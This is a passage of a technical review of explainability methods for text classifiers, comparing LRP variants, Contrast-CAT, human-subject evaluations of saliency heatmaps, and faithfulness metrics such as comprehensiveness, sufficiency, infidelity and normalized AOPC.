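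Bakish and colleagues tested it on language models fine-tuned to classify IMDB reviews, using tests that restore or remove tokens, like those of Ali and colleagues. The table shows the restoring test results for two of the models. The area measures the class prediction as tokens are restored, and the error measures how far the output is from its original value.

| Method | LLaMa 2-7B, area (higher is better) | LLaMa 2-7B, error (lower is better) | Tiny-LLaMa, area (higher is better) | Tiny-LLaMa, error (lower is better) |
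|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.629 | 0.803 | 8.065 |
| Positional relevance only | 0.771 | 6.792 | 0.788 | 3.918 |
| PA-LRP | 0.796 | 6.521 | 0.806 | 4.915 |

PA-LRP beats AttnLRP on all four measures here. In the removing test, however, its error for Tiny-LLaMa is slightly higher (4.082 compared with 4.030), although Bakish and colleagues say that PA-LRP does better throughout. They also report that it reduces error for Tiny-LLaMa by 51%, but the reduction is 39%; the 51% is for positional relevance alone.

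Positional relevance does surprisingly well by itself, but this doesn't mean that LLaMa classifies reviews largely by word order. A rotated query or key contains the word's content as well as its position, so half of its relevance still reflects which word mattered, even when the method labels it positional.

The improvement may also come from how PA-LRP computes its final word scores, which add up only the positive relevances from the word embedding and from the positions in every layer. Without this step for collecting positional relevance, the area for LLaMa 2-7B falls to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779, and two of the other three measures are also worse than AttnLRP's. The gain therefore depends on discarding negative values. The final scores don't add up to the class score, and like SA's, they can't mark a word as evidence against the class. A version of AttnLRP that also kept only positive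 relevances would be a useful control.

### Smaller and larger units

Most LRP software needs separate code for each type of layer, and often for each model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) describes DynamicLRP, which attaches rules to elementary operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Deep learning software already records these operations to compute slopes, but it doesn't always store the values that LRP needs. For example, the slope of a + b is 1 for both inputs, so the software can discard a and b. DynamicLRP postpones dividing relevance at such a step until it has recovered the missing values from elsewhere in the record.

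It has rules for 47 operations, which cover 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in 15 models, including RoBERTa, Llama 3.2 and Mamba. Lee and Millan Arias tested it on question answering, where its top token was in the model's predicted answer 97.5% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large. The answer is easier to locate than the evidence for a sentiment label because it is a short passage of the text.

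Dependence on implementation matters more when relevance rules are defined for single operations. Lee and Millan Arias propose dividing the relevance of a sum in proportion to the absolute size of each term. For 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, the three terms receive relevances of 0.6, 0.4 and 1 if the program calculates 3 − 2 first, but 1.5, 0.33 and 0.17 if it calculates −2 + 1 first. The ordinary ε-rule with a tiny stabilizer gives 3, −2 and 1 in both cases and keeps the negative sign.

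You and colleagues suggest the opposite, treating a whole attention block as one unit so that LRP no longer depends on the steps inside it. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, developed a way to check how much the choice of unit matters. They applied integrated gradients to the attention and feed-forward parts of a BERT layer separately, combined the results, and compared them with integrated gradients for the whole layer. The agreement between the two depended mainly on the baseline for the attention part. The best baseline replaced all the input tokens with the embedding of the token whose output they were explaining. The study concerns information flow within a layer and doesn't compare explanations of classifiers, but a similar comparison would show whether You and colleagues' proposal changes word scores in practice.

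### Comparing a text with other texts

*Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) explains BERT classifiers by multiplying gradients by activations, as gradient × input does, but first subtracts the activations of a reference text to which the model gives almost no probability for the target class. The subtraction is meant to remove shared features that are irrelevant to the class. The method then weights each result by the attention the token receives and adds the results over all layers.

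It repeats the calculation with 30 reference texts per class. For each explanation, it deletes the top tokens one by one, records how far the class probability falls, and keeps the explanation only if the average drop is unusually large. It then averages the explanations it kept to get the final scores.

The main test then removes the highest-ranked tokens and again measures the fall in probability. Higher values are better.

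| Method | Amazon | Yelp | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LRP | 0.242 | 0.190 | 0.310 | 0.233 |
| Partial LRP | 0.463 | 0.447 | 0.400 | 0.364 |
| LRP with attention gradients | 0.461 | 0.473 | 0.432 | 0.458 |
| Contrast-CAT, random references | 0.513 | 0.496 | 0.433 | 0.634 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.654 | 0.738 |

The lead is large, but the method selects its explanations with nearly the same test that later scores them. The version with random references replaces the whole selection procedure, so the table doesn't show how much of its lower score comes from worse references and how much from the missing deletion step. A fairer comparison would let every method generate many candidate explanations and keep those that do best on deletion.

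The LRP baselines are also old. Full LRP dates from 2017, and Achtibat and colleagues report that it can be numerically unstable and fails to conserve relevance in attention. Partial LRP comes from *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), which used LRP to score attention heads and did not propagate relevance all the way back to the input words. Han and colleagues include neither CP-LRP nor AttnLRP, so their results don't show whether Contrast-CAT would beat current LRP methods.

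Their check on the target class is useful for any method. They explained each prediction twice, once for the predicted class and once for another, and compared the two word rankings. On SST-2, the average rank correlation was 0.957 for partial LRP, 0.712 for full LRP and below 0.05 for Contrast-CAT. With only two classes, evidence for one is usually evidence against the other, so nearly identical rankings mean that a method finds influential words without identifying which label they support.

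## Readers as judges of explanations

People who use an explanation usually see only a text with some words highlighted. They can judge whether those words suit the label, but they can't see whether the classifier used them. Researchers have therefore given readers tasks with checkable answers, such as guessing what a classifier predicted. The explanations readers like best often aren't the ones that help them most with these tasks.

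### What a strange heatmap can mean

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, give three reasons why highlighted words may differ from those a person would choose. The explanation method may be poor, the classifier may be inaccurate, or the classifier may reason differently from people. The heatmap looks equally strange in each case, so readers can't tell from it which reason applies.

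*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) describes a film review that a network wrongly labelled positive. The highlighted words included "hair", "unhappy", "quentin" and "clint". The network had learned from its training reviews to associate "quentin" and "clint" with praise, so the explanation is better than it looks. In another example, a network labelled an e-mail from an atheism newsgroup as Christianity. The highlighted words, which included "thank", "mail" and "seminary", were all more common in the Christianity newsgroup, and deleting a small share of the e-mail's words changed the label. The explanation had found words that mattered, but readers guessed that the network had predicted atheism.

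A sensible heatmap is just as ambiguous. A program could read only the predicted label and highlight praise in "positive" reviews and complaints in "negative" ones. Its heatmaps would usually look convincing, but they would never show the network's reliance on "clint". A better check is to replace "clint" with another name in several reviews. If the positive score falls, the highlighting of "clint" reflects a flaw in the classifier.

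### Misreading the colours

Readers may also misread the scores. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences with words coloured at random intensities. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

Colour had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight characters, perhaps because a longer word covers a larger coloured area. Words with strong sentiment received higher ratings too, which suggests that the workers' ratings partly reflected which words they would have relied on themselves. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3 because they didn't see why a full stop would matter.

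Word length also affected ratings in a German fact-checking version with 25 participants and in a study of 60 people who saw real integrated gradients scores. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed this effect. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* that the marking of neighbouring words also changes how important a word seems.

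### Comparing explanations with human-marked words

Another approach is to ask people which words justify a label and compare their choices with the explanation. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (Mohseni and Ragan, 2018) provides such a benchmark for text and image classifiers. A common measure is intersection over union, the number of words that both the people and the method marked, divided by the number that either marked.

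Suppose people mark "dull", "predictable" and "plot" in a negative review, but the classifier relied on "dull", "plot" and an actor's name. A faithful explanation scores 0.5 because two of the four distinct words appear in both lists. An explanation that wrongly replaces the name with "predictable" scores 1. When a classifier is flawed, a plausible explanation can therefore score higher than a faithful one. Arras and colleagues object to human-marked phrases, as they do to linear coefficients, because both ignore the rest of the sentence.

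People also disagree about which words to mark. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement of 0.49 on the words marked in English hate-speech data and 0.62 in Portuguese data, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *LiTEx* (2025), two annotators marked the words that supported a given written explanation. Their overlap with each other was 0.889, but their overlap with the dataset's original marks was only 0.659 and 0.712. A method that scores 0.7 on such data may match the original marks as well as another person would.

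Muscato and colleagues trained BERT classifiers to align their attention weights with the human marks, then used those weights as explanations. On the English data, the version that best matched the marks had a word-overlap score of 0.681, and removing its top words lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.406. Another version matched the marks less well, at 0.504, but removing its top words lowered the probability more, by 0.479. On the Portuguese data, one version was best on both measures. Plausibility and faithfulness can therefore conflict, but don't always. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also reports a tension between the two.

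### Three tasks for readers

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested nine methods on one-dimensional convolutional networks similar to the newsgroup classifier. One network labelled Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and the other sorted scientific abstracts into computer science, mathematics and physics. Two methods were random baselines. LIME, LRP with the ε-rule and DeepLIFT scored words, and LRP and DeepLIFT also scored sequences of two to four words (n-grams). Grad-CAM-Text multiplied each filter's output by its slope, ignoring negative slopes, and traced the result back to n-grams. The last method used decision trees trained to imitate the network's final layers.

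Readers did three tasks:

1. **Choose the better model.** Readers saw a text and the three strongest pieces of evidence from each of two networks that had predicted the same class. One network was deliberately worse because of too little training or training on narrow subtopics.
2. **Infer the predicted class.** Readers saw only the three strongest pieces of evidence for a prediction made with over 90% confidence.
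3. **Investigate an uncertain prediction.** Readers saw the class probabilities and three pieces of evidence on each side, but not the text, and guessed its true class. The network's confidence was below 70%.

Each task used 100 texts per dataset, half of them misclassified. For the reviews, 367 crowdworkers took part, and three answered each question. For the abstracts, 121 people with relevant university training took part, and one answered each question. Readers gained 1 point for a correct answer if they were confident and 0.5 if they were not, and lost the same amounts for a wrong answer. The table gives the average scores.

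| Method | Better model, reviews | Better model, abstracts | Predicted class, reviews | Predicted class, abstracts | True class, reviews | True class, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random n-grams | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| LIME, words | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
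| LRP, n-grams | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| DeepLIFT, n-grams | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Decision trees | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.10 | −0.11 |

No method was very good at revealing the worse model. On the reviews, even the best score was not significantly above the random baselines, and the workers agreed little more than by chance. On the abstracts, LRP with n-grams scored 0.24 when both networks were right but −0.01 when both were wrong. Readers also tended to prefer whichever network had more highlighted evidence. The task may be hard, since the worse review network still had an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the better one, and probably used sensible words in many reviews.

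LIME conveyed the predicted class best, including on misclassified reviews, where it scored 0.64 and word-level LRP scored −0.01. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni attribute this to LIME selecting words whose removal greatly lowers the class probability. LRP can highlight a word that raises the scores of several classes. But the task also rewards plausibility. The imaginary program that reads only the label would do very well, while a faithful explanation that showed "clint" would do badly.

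LRP did better with n-grams than with single words, and the study recommends showing relevant words in context. On the abstracts, however, random n-grams beat random words by 0.22, more than the 0.18 LRP gained from using n-grams, so much of the benefit there may come from showing more text.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found that LRP with n-grams worked fairly well for uncertain predictions. This finding rests mainly on the abstracts, because LRP's score of 0.08 on the reviews is hardly better than the 0.05 for random words. In one case, the network predicted physics with a probability of 0.48 and gave computer science, the correct class, only 0.07. LRP's evidence for physics, which included "the Wasserstein distance" and "derive policy gradients", was unconvincing, so the reader confidently chose computer science. LIME often found good evidence for both classes, which may have left readers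 undecided.

### Guessing what the classifier predicted

Nguyen compared human performance with automatic deletion scores. The classifiers were small neural networks that labelled film reviews as positive or negative and newsgroup posts as Christianity or atheism. Crowdworkers saw the full text with the top 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed the network's prediction, a task called forward simulation. Five workers judged each case, giving 8,100 judgements for film reviews and 7,200 for newsgroup posts.

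The automatic measure in the table is the switching point, the percentage of words that must be deleted, in order of relevance, before the label changes. A lower switching point is better. The signed gradient is the unsquared slope.

| Method | Films, switching point | Films, correct guesses | Newsgroups, switching point | Newsgroups, correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.4% | 52.2% | 88.8% | 61.6% |
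| LIME, 500 samples | 19.7% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 74.0% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 6.6% | 85.1% | 25.9% | 76.1% |
| Leave-one-out | 6.4% | 86.8% | 26.6% | 74.4% |
| Signed gradient | 6.4% | 85.1% | 22.3% | 79.0% |

The switching point and human accuracy both separate random highlights from real explanations, but large improvements in the switching point come with only small improvements in human accuracy. With 5,000 samples instead of 500, LIME needs about half as many deletions on the newsgroup texts, but workers' accuracy rises by only 2.1 percentage points.

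Across individual film reviews, the correlations between human accuracy and the switching point ranged from −0.08 to −0.28, depending on the predicted class and whether the prediction was right. A second measure, the average fall in probability as the top ten words are deleted, correlated slightly more strongly with accuracy, at 0.15 to 0.37. For one group of correctly classified newsgroup posts, both correlations had the wrong sign. Nguyen suggests that the classifier's use of spurious words may have confused the workers. A regression on the film data that combined the switching point with the classifier's confidence and the type of prediction explained only about 18% of the variation in human accuracy.

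Misclassified texts are the most informative, because workers who judge only the text will guess the network's answer wrong. When the network had labelled a positive film review negative, workers guessed its answer 36% of the time with ten random words highlighted and 78% of the time when leave-one-out chose the words. The leave-one-out highlights therefore gave workers information about the network that the review did not.

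Nguyen also replaced eight of the ten words highlighted by the signed gradient with random ones. Human accuracy on the film reviews fell from about 86% to 65%, and the average fall in probability in the deletion test shrank from 0.263 to 0.041. Worse explanations therefore lower readers' accuracy, but less sharply than they lower the deletion score.

### When readers prefer the wrong explanation

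Asking readers to rate an explanation is simpler than testing whether it helps them, but their ratings can be misleading. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) collected over 2,100 responses on text and tabular data. Ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped with counterfactual simulation, in which people see an explained prediction and then predict the model's output for an altered version of the input.

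Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, found a clear conflict between how well participants felt they understood a detector's decisions and how well they predicted them. The 36 participants, all with a background in computer science, first saw the detector's decisions on some documents and guessed its decisions on others. They then saw explanations for the first set and guessed again on the second. Each participant saw explanations from one of three methods: LIME, SHAP (which estimates Shapley values) or Anchor (which gives if-then rules). Participants rated how well they felt they understood a decision on a scale from 1 to 5.

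| Method | Correct before | Correct after | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.60 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 3.06 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.57 |

LIME was rated highest and was the only method with a significant change in accuracy, which fell by almost ten percentage points (p = 0.006). On hybrid documents that mixed human and machine sentences, LIME's top word came from the right kind of sentence 54.6% of the time, compared with 56.5% for random scores and 69.2% for SHAP. However, when fewer than ten words were deleted, removing LIME's top words lowered accuracy slightly faster than removing SHAP's. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that showing only ten words made LIME less useful, but the groups were small and they didn't test this. The task may also matter, because the signs of machine-generated text are subtle, whereas words of praise are easy to connect with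 a positive label.

Some recent studies still rely on ratings. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) asked 30 volunteers to rate its explanations in a pilot. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to compare LRP highlights with written explanations of why a product review was fake or genuine. Participants strongly preferred the written explanations, by 1.29 standard deviations from neutral for understandability, 1.19 for trust and 0.66 for mental effort.

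These effects are large, but ratings of satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99, so participants may have expressed one general preference. The study did not measure faithfulness. It gave a language model the review and asked it to decide whether the review was fake, then justify the decision with cues that people find meaningful. The resulting text need not reflect anything in the classifier that LRP explained, so greater trust in it could be misplaced. Naveed and colleagues do have a reasonable case against highlighting words here, because fake and genuine reviews use much the same words, and people judge them by tone, consistency and detail, which isolated words rarely show.

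### Useful and faithful

Explanations can improve users' performance without being faithful to the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and so make better decisions, although no heatmap showed what the classifier had used. An unfaithful method can score well on Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's third task for the same reason.

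Forward simulation is closer to a test of faithfulness, because the correct answer is the classifier's prediction. But if readers see the explanation while they guess, it can give away the label. *Evaluating Explainable AI* avoids this by testing people on inputs without explanations, and it balances correct and incorrect predictions so that knowing the true label doesn't help. Researchers could also deliberately vary how faithful the explanations are. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) does this for time series, with heatmaps that overlap the decisive region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

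A faithful explanation is still inadequate if nobody can use it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that researchers should name their audience and judge explanations partly by what that audience can do with them. The list containing "thank", "mail" and "seminary" misled crowdworkers, but a developer could use it to find a flaw in the training data. For lay readers, Nguyen suggests adding the evidence against the prediction, such as "atheism" and "atheists", and showing how often each highlighted word occurs in the two newsgroups. Readers could then see why the classifier counted "thank" as evidence for Christianity, without the explanation having to replace it with a more plausible word.

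## When faithfulness scores rank explanations differently

Automatic scores avoid the problems of human judgement, but different scores can favour different explanations of the same prediction. A tester can remove the highlighted words, keep only those words, or check whether the relevances predict the effect of changing the text. All three are reasonable ways to measure faithfulness, but they share the weakness of running the classifier on altered texts that may be unlike its training data.

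### Three scores

Let s(x) be the probability that a classifier gives its predicted class for the text x, and let R be the words that an explanation selects, such as the ten with the highest relevance. DeYoung and colleagues defined two scores for such selections in 2020, as part of a benchmark called ERASER:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone).

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the selected words are missing, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the selected words remain, so lower is better. Some studies use variants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, for example, counts how often the label changes instead of measuring the drop in probability.

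Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the size of the relevances as well as their order:

infidelity = E[(Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²].

Here φᵢ is the relevance of input i, I is a random perturbation that the tester subtracts from the input, and E is the average over perturbations. The sum is the drop that the explanation predicts, and s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual drop. Lower is better. If each word counts as 1 when present and 0 when blanked, the predicted drop is the total relevance of the blanked words.

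### One review, opposite preferences

Suppose a film review contains "superb", "brilliant" and "funny". The probability of a positive label starts at 0.1. It rises by 0.5 if the review contains "superb", "brilliant" or both, and by 0.3 if it contains "funny". The full review gets 0.9. Two explanations each select two words.

| Selected words | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
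|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb", "brilliant" | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| "superb", "funny" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |

Comprehensiveness ranks "superb" and "brilliant" first, because removing both substitutes lowers the probability most. Sufficiency ranks "superb" and "funny" first, because a second substitute adds nothing. Both results describe the classifier correctly. If the tester counts only label changes at a threshold of 0.5, comprehensiveness still ranks the first pair higher, but sufficiency ranks the two pairs equally because either pair alone is enough for a positive label.

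Infidelity can even rank the same explanations differently when the perturbations change. Leave-one-out gives the three words relevances of 0, 0 and 0.3, while their Shapley values are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.3.

| Relevances | Infidelity, blanking one word at a time | Infidelity, blanking two words at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.083 |
| Shapley values | 0.042 | 0.042 |

Leave-one-out scores perfectly when the test blanks single words, because it measures exactly those effects. It scores worse than Shapley values when the test blanks pairs, because it predicts no drop when both "superb" and "brilliant" are blanked.

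### What each score takes an explanation to claim

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of the three scores can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses one model with four features and a score of 20 for the full input. It compares three explanations, selecting the two features with the highest relevance in each.

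| Relevances of the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each score ranks a different explanation first. Infidelity again ranks leave-one-out, in the first row, best because the perturbations remove one feature at a time. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the faithfulness scores can disagree even when no feature counts against the class. The proof shows that rankings can reverse, but not how often they do in trained text classifiers.

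Shanklin and colleagues describe each score by three choices: which altered inputs the tester compares with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how the tester combines the results. For comprehensiveness, the tester makes one comparison, with the selected words removed, and counts a large drop as favourable. For infidelity, the tester makes many comparisons, counts a small prediction error as favourable and averages the results. They describe eight existing scores this way and find that the scores rely on different interpretations of what an explanation claims. Highlighted words could mean "the prediction depends on these" or "these are enough for the prediction". Because requiring faithfulness does not settle which claim is meant, Shanklin and colleagues argue that the intended use must justify the choice.

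Their example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by their Shapley values, calculated against an approved reference applicant. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named factor.

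A notice meant to help applicants improve or correct their records should arguably name one of the factors behind the joint effect. Ranking factors by their individual effects does not always achieve this. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one alone changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice is a reason to choose a reference applicant close to the approval threshold, but does not determine how to treat joint effects. The intended use can therefore rule out some scores and still leave more than one.

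The same reasoning applies to text. A developer who wants to know whether a label depends on an actor's name needs a test that removes the name. If a moderator will read only the highlighted part of a long comment, the highlighted words need to be sufficient for the label.

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) tests the scores themselves by measuring their diagnosticity, the probability that a score rates the more faithful of two explanations higher. Since it is usually unknown which explanation is more faithful, the study uses pairs in which one very likely is. According to *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), comprehensiveness and sufficiency did better on this test than other scores. That is a good reason to prefer them for detecting poor explanations, but two scores can both rate random words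 poorly and still rank two good selections of words differently.

### Ten scores on the same text classifiers

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to explain other models and compared it with eight existing methods on ten scores. The text tasks used IMDb film reviews and AG News articles, each with an LSTM and a transformer classifier. The table shows part of the results for the transformer classifier trained on IMDb.

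| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Monotonicity (higher is better) | Infidelity as a correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaith | 0.189 | 0.806 | 0.203 | 0.047 |
| Occlusion | 0.210 | 0.760 | 0.071 | 0.308 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.307 | 0.766 | 0.037 | 0.128 |
| LIME | 0.638 | 0.817 | 0.075 | 0.040 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.655 | 0.819 | 0.979 | 0.052 |

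Deletion measures how much of the class score remains as words are removed in order of relevance, and insertion measures how quickly the score recovers as they are added back. Monotonicity correlates relevance with how much the output varies under perturbation. The last column replaces Yeh and colleagues' squared error with a correlation, so doubling all the relevances would not change it.

Kernel SHAP is the best of the nine methods on insertion and monotonicity and the worst on deletion. Apart from ties, insertion ranks the eight existing methods in exactly the reverse of their deletion order. Guo and colleagues estimated Kernel SHAP and LIME from only ten altered texts each, far too few to determine a separate relevance for each token in reviews of up to 200 tokens. Deletion ranks these two methods last, as expected, but insertion ranks them first, so the disagreement probably doesn't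 arise because the two metrics reward different kinds of good explanation. Insertion scores also range only from 0.760 to 0.819 across methods, so the insertion ranking is less trustworthy. Monotonicity gives even stranger results, with Kernel SHAP at 0.994 and LIME at −0.844 on the LSTM trained on IMDb, although both rely on ten samples.

DeepFaith has the best average rank on both IMDb classifiers and ties for best on both AG News classifiers. Despite these averages, it ranks eighth out of nine on the infidelity correlation in the table. Guo and colleagues trained it partly to make its relevances correlate with the effects of perturbations, and they filtered its training explanations with the same ten scores they later used to evaluate it. Its results show that a network can learn to do well on these scores, but they are not independent evidence that its explanations are more faithful.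 The text comparison does not include LRP.

Guo and colleagues also prove that a single explanation can be optimal on all ten scores. This does not contradict the result of Shanklin and colleagues, because the proof assumes that removing a set of words with a higher total relevance never has a smaller effect than removing a set with a lower one. No relevances meet this condition for the three-word review. Blanking "funny" alone has a larger effect than blanking "brilliant" alone, so "funny" would need the higher relevance. But blanking "superb" and "brilliant" has a larger effect than blanking "superb" and "funny", so "brilliant" would need the higher relevance. The theorem therefore does not apply to classifiers that treat some words as substitutes in this way.

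### Texts unlike the training data

As with the newsgroup posts, a deletion test can produce texts unlike the training data. A drop in the class score may then mean that the text has lost evidence for the class, or only that the classifier responds unpredictably to strange input. The problem is often worse for sufficiency tests, which may keep only a few disconnected words.

*Robust Infidelity* (2023) describes a BERT news classifier that labels an article beginning "venezuela prepares for chavez recall vote" as World, but changes the label to Business when "vote" is replaced with an unknown-word token. A deletion test would count "vote" as important evidence for World. However, replacing it with "election", which means nearly the same here, also changes the label to Business. The deletion test alone cannot show whether the classifier relies on the exact word "vote" or whether the prediction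 is so unstable that many small changes would reverse it.

Madsen and colleagues found clearer evidence of the problem in RoBERTa classifiers. When every word is masked, a classifier can do no better than predict the most common class, except by using the text's length. Classifiers with ordinary training did worse than that, so the masks had pushed them towards wrong answers as well as removing information. RoBERTa's original training includes masks, but models of this type are usually trained with only 12% or 15% of words masked, and later training on a classification task can make them lose the ability to handle masks.

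### Retraining or training with masks

One remedy, which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, is to remove the supposedly important words from both the training and test texts and then train a new classifier. Because the new classifier has trained on altered texts, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. This requires a new round of training for every explanation method and every amount of removal.

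The result also describes a different classifier from the one being explained. Suppose the original classifier relied only on "superb", although "brilliant" appeared in the same reviews. With "superb" removed, a new classifier could learn to use "brilliant" and stay accurate, which would make a correct explanation look wrong. Recalculating the relevances after each removal, as in the RoBERTa experiment, reduces this problem. Retraining can also leak the true label, because the choice of words to remove may depend on it.

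Madsen and colleagues avoided retraining by training RoBERTa with masked texts. They left half of the texts in each batch intact, and on 16 datasets the method did not lower accuracy on ordinary texts. They also used a statistical test to compare the network's internal values for masked test texts with those for similarly masked validation texts. Only the classifiers trained with masks consistently passed the test, although passing it cannot prove that the inputs are familiar to the classifier.

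The table compares the two remedies on SST2 film reviews and bAbI-2, a synthetic question-answering task. The scores are percentages of the area an ideal unsigned explanation would achieve, and all methods use unsigned relevances.

| Method | SST2, retraining | SST2, training with masks | bAbI-2, retraining | bAbI-2, training with masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 26.1 | 40.4 | 57.8 | 96.3 |
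| Gradient × input | 18.6 | 23.5 | 48.1 | 92.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.9 | 45.3 | 42.0 | 98.3 |

Retraining and training with masks rank the explanations in the same order on SST2. On bAbI-2, integrated gradients ranks last with retraining and first with masks, but its lead with masks is within the margin of error. Madsen and colleagues warn that the comparison is imperfect because the classifiers differ and retraining can leak the label. The higher scores for training with masks therefore do not prove that it makes the explanations more faithful.

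Training with masks takes less compute than repeated retraining, and people can use the same classifier that was tested. It needs up to about twice as many passes through the training data as training without masks, and some runs of the larger RoBERTa model on the bAbI tasks were unstable. It also requires control over training, so an outside auditor can't apply it to an existing classifier.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters that learns to reconstruct masked words during its original training. Inputs with masked words therefore resemble its training data, but this holds only for models built this way.

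An alternative for existing models is to replace the removed words with fluent text. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a second model to generate the replacements for SST-2, IMDb and AG News. The altered texts resembled normal input both for classifiers trained on the task and for general instruction-following models. This approach needs a generator, and the new words also affect the prediction. If "dull" replaces "superb", the positive score drops both because praise was removed and because criticism was added.

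### Comparing scores across models

Even perfect explanations can get different scores on different models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two linear models whose features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in one and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the other, for a total of 1 in each. Removing the features in the correct order gives cumulative drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 in the first model, an average of 0.75. The second model's average is 0.90 because most of its evidence is in one feature, although the two explanations are equally faithful.

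The remedy is to find the lowest and highest average drops that any order of removal could produce for a given text and model, then rescale the score:

normalized score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible faithfulness score was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for one BERT classifier. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for the first and far below it for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared such scores across models without adjusting for differences in the highest possible score.

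They then tested classifiers based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The table gives the rank correlation between the results before and after normalization, where 1 means the same order.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
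| IMDb | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalization usually changes the ranking of models more than that of explanation methods. Edin and colleagues call this pattern consistent, but normalizing sufficiency on SNLI changed the order of the methods and not that of the models. For a single text and model, normalization cannot change which method scores better, because it rescales every score in the same way. It can still change which method has the better average over many texts, because the limits used for rescaling differ from text to text.

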